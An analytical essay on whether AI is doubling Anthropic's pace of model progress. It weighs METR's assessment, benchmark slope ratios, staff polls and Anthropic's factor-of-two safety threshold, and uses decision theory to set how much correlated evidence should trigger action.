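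The public case is weaker because METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. With an estimate of 1.4 and the same standard error, the ratio would be about 0.9, so the data would not favour either hypothesis. The strength of the public case therefore depends heavily on which comparison is right, and the published figures are not enough to determine that.

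Mowshowitz says that adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the system card for a Claude Haiku model, to 1.9, and that they count against the theory of a single jump at Mythos. However, dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and took them to be different checkpoints (saved versions) of the same models. If so, their results share some of the same chance variation, and they add less evidence than two independent models would.

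### The overall verdict and its cause

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous, and METR said it would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. The team based its conclusion partly on the redacted evidence, so it is not just the AECI estimate rounded.

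METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

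A different explanation comes from a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread begun in 2024. In it, nostalgebraist argued that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models about doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that the same happened with Anthropic's models in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up, because they weren't good enough at the time. The second speed-up might therefore also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic making the same gain a year after OpenAI.

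Both explanations predict the bend in the AECI, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the bend doesn't favour either one. Evidence from inside the research process could separate them, but Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are redacted. The explanations also overlap, since METR thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. They differ mainly over why progress was still fast a year later. A one-time change in training method would be enough to explain progress that stays at one faster rate, but if progress keeps speeding up as the models improve, that would favour METR's explanation.

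An outsider can still use a verdict whose evidence is hidden, by estimating how often METR would reach it with and without a doubling. Suppose METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if there had been one and 5% of the time if nothing had changed. The verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 12, which raises a 10% prior to 57%. Also multiplying by the AECI's ratio of 11 would give 94%, but this would count the AECI twice, because METR had already used it to reach its verdict.

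### Which lines of evidence share data

| Line of evidence | Main source of error | What it shares |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, including the slope ratios in Anthropic's system cards | Choice of benchmarks, luck in a few models | Models and benchmarks with the ECI |
| Staff polls and interviews | People's impressions of their own work | The same workforce |
| Code per engineer | Longer or less useful code | The same workforce, but not its opinions |
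| Training compute and headcount | Company definitions and records | Neither benchmark scores nor opinions |
| Revenue | Prices and market share | Only the models themselves |
| Commentary on METR's assessment | Any error METR made | All of METR's data |

The last row is easy to overlook. Lorica, Bot Mutiny, Brinsa, Mowshowitz and the Associated Press all reported that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast, but they were reporting the same assessment, so their reports count as one piece of evidence.

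Polls measure opinions and code records measure output, so they overlap less than they might seem to. In October, Anthropic informally polled its staff by emoji vote, and they reported an average speed-up of about 12-fold from its best internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Kwa started from the eightfold rise in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, their research output would rise by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because AI tends to write longer code and people use it for projects they would otherwise have skipped. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

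Neither figure says directly how fast the *models* improve, because research also needs compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a simple conversion, by Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of AI progress = ⅔ × (labour speed-up)^0.55 + ⅓

The last third of progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Kwa's figure of 2.5 therefore implies a pace of 1.4, and the poll's 12 implies 2.9. Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would change the pace implied by the poll to 1.7 and 4.1 respectively.

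Cotra made the calculation in the other direction, starting from a doubling of overall progress. That would require discoveries to arrive two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raised the figure to about 10 because each discovery is harder than the last, and said it fitted the staff's 12 well. The two numbers come from different data, so the match carries some weight. But the conversion can produce such a wide range of results that the numbers were unlikely to conflict.

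### Anthropic's factor-of-two threshold

This evidence matters most for judging whether Anthropic has reached its own safety threshold, which it would meet if AI doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic's statements on this changed considerably during 2026.

In April, the system card for Mythos Preview described the effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. The company estimated that a doubling would need roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research took this to mean about a 40-fold uplift, since the staff survey showed a fourfold gain. Greenblatt thought about fivefold would be enough. October's poll figure of 12 is well above Greenblatt's threshold but far below 40, so whether it suggests a doubling depends on which threshold is used.

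The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

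In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In its share-sale filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it.

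Some of this disagreement comes from applying a sharp cutoff to an uncertain estimate. With the standard error of 0.29 used above, and no other information, an estimate of 1.97 leaves a 48% chance that the true ratio is above 2, and an estimate of 1.9 leaves a 43% chance. In both cases, a claim that the pace has doubled, or that it hasn't, is nearly as likely to be wrong as right. Stating the probability would be far more informative than either claim.

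The answer also depends on how the threshold is worded. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it only 1.8-fold, less than the doubling due to AI described in April. But the policy in force since July requires only that the doubling be *plausibly* attributable to AI, which a majority share might satisfy. METR's baseline may also have been a slow period for Anthropic. If so, measuring from the fastest earlier rate, as the policy requires, would lower the ratio.

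A threshold that leaves out compute can miss much of the speedup in research. Kwa calculated that if compute grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would already be moving about five times as fast when AI's own contribution reached a factor of 2.

### Todd's indicators after half a year

Todd's review, written soon after Mythos Preview appeared in the spring, shows how such a judgment can be sound. Todd concluded that an acceleration led by Anthropic might have begun but it was too early to tell. He listed five things to watch: Mythos's time horizon at an 80% success rate, whether the next one or two big releases were above trend on the ECI, Anthropic's revenue, better estimates of how much AI helped researchers, and the price of compute.

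Opus 4.7 was close to Anthropic's old trend, and in early September the ECI record was almost 3 points below Epoch AI's projection. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 was at the upper limit of the projected range. An analyst who had judged only by "the next one or two releases" would have concluded that progress was not accelerating, and might have had to reverse that within months. A gradual acceleration could easily produce this pattern, but so could a run of ordinary models followed by a lucky one.

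There are now more estimates of how much AI helps researchers, but they haven't converged. Todd's spring figure of about 1.6 came from Greenblatt, and the AI Futures team had a similar estimate. Since then, METR's survey, Kwa's calculation and the October polls have produced figures from 1.4 to 12, partly because they measure different things. Redwood Research distinguishes between everyone working faster at everything, the company having more staff, and current tasks taking less time. Making everyone ten times faster at everything is worth much more than having ten times as many employees, who would have to coordinate with each other.

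Revenue and compute prices were likely to be less decisive. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first quarter, and Todd expected a shortage of compute to end that pace whatever happened to capabilities. Slower revenue growth would therefore be about as likely with or without an acceleration in AI progress, which gives it a likelihood ratio near 1. Higher chip prices could reflect faster algorithms or the popularity of coding tools. Todd expected a time horizon of about 6 hours at 80% success and 40 hours at 50%, but 40 hours is far above what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

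Todd's doubts about the cause have held up less well. One of his two favoured explanations for Mythos was an unusually large increase in training compute, but METR later ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Todd also thought AI helped researchers too little to explain it. That may have been true in April, since METR gives other factors a large role in late 2025, but it may have been out of date by October. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Todd had relied on Greenblatt's estimate, so the errors in the two sceptical forecasts were not independent.

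### What each kind of error costs

How much evidence is enough depends on the consequences of a mistake. A false alarm might make a company slow its research unnecessarily, lose ground to rivals and be less likely to believe the next warning. A missed acceleration might leave only months to finish safety work planned to take years. Greenblatt wrote that learning of a true fourfold speed-up in labour would move the median forecast for fully automated coding from four years away to about 1.3.

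If a false alarm costs *F*, a missed acceleration costs *M*, and *p* is the probability of an acceleration, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F* and waiting has one of *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore better when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

The next table gives this cut-off, and the combined likelihood ratio needed to reach it from a 10% prior.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act above | Ratio needed |
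|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 80% | 36 |
| Equal | 50% | 9 |
| 4 times | 20% | 2.25 |
| 9 times | 10% | 1 |

In the last row, the analyst should act on the prior alone. The usual 5% significance level is set without regard to the harm from either kind of error, and there is no reason to expect it to suit all of these cases.

The five signals from earlier, with errors correlated at 0.6, give a 36% probability that progress is accelerating. If a false alarm causes a loss of 10 units and a miss a loss of 40, the expected loss is 6.4 from acting and 14.4 from waiting, so acting is better. If both losses are 10, acting still has an expected loss of 6.4, but waiting has one of 3.6, so waiting is better. An analyst who wrongly treated the signals as independent would put the probability at 96% and act in both cases, so ignoring the correlation reverses the decision when the two losses are similar.

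Decision-makers usually have options milder than a halt. Suppose an outside audit costs 1 unit and would halve the loss from a missed acceleration from 40 to 20. The audit is better than waiting once the probability of acceleration exceeds 5%, and a full response is better than the audit only above 30%. A company could then commission the audit on quite weak evidence and save the full response for stronger evidence. This is a good reason to set an early warning threshold that the company expects to cross well before the danger is serious.

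The consequences of being wrong should affect how probable an acceleration must be before someone acts on it, but not the estimate of that probability. If analysts call an acceleration "likely" because missing it would be terrible, readers who also weigh that harm will count it twice and overreact. The opposite mistake is to report "no acceleration" when the evidence is merely too weak to justify an expensive response.

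### Fixed rules and expert judgment

A fixed rule, like a preregistered test, settles the analysis in advance. Its main advantage is that a company judging itself can't later treat 1.97 as less than 2 in one document and as "imminently" 2 in another. Outsiders can also simulate the rule to measure its false-alarm rate, which nobody can do for a judgment reached in conversation.

But a rule can use only the evidence its writers foresaw. A rule based on the AECI could return 1.1 or 2.9 depending on an assumption about task difficulty that the data can't settle, and it would return a number even after most benchmarks had become too easy. It also wouldn't show whether an acceleration was due to AI or to hiring. METR's researchers could ask about the cause and look at measures that nobody had thought to put in a formula.

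Judgment can also support a conclusion whose original argument was flawed. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR said that on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It still agreed with that conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of reports that the model had automated any key field.

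But expert judgment is hard to check, and experts who read the same files tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three assessors start at 10% and each reach 60% after seeing the same data. Treating their judgments as independent evidence would give 99.6%, when the right answer could still be 60%. Their agreement mostly shows that they read the data alike. It is more useful to know that METR's team was not unanimous, and knowing how many disagreed and what figure each of them had in mind would help further.

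The two approaches can be combined. A fixed rule works well for deciding when a review must start, because an unnecessary review does little harm and a company has a motive to delay one. The reviewers can then weigh the evidence case by case, if they write down their prior, their grouping of the signals and a ratio for each group before they discuss the total. Someone who thinks hiring explains more than the reviewers assumed, or that two of the groups overlap, can change that one number and see how the answer changes.

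Better inputs would help either approach. Redwood Research wants an outside body to survey or interview staff at every AI company in the same way, define the speed-up precisely, and give more weight to people who have thought about that definition than to a representative sample. Asking the same questions every few months would also show how fast the answers are changing.
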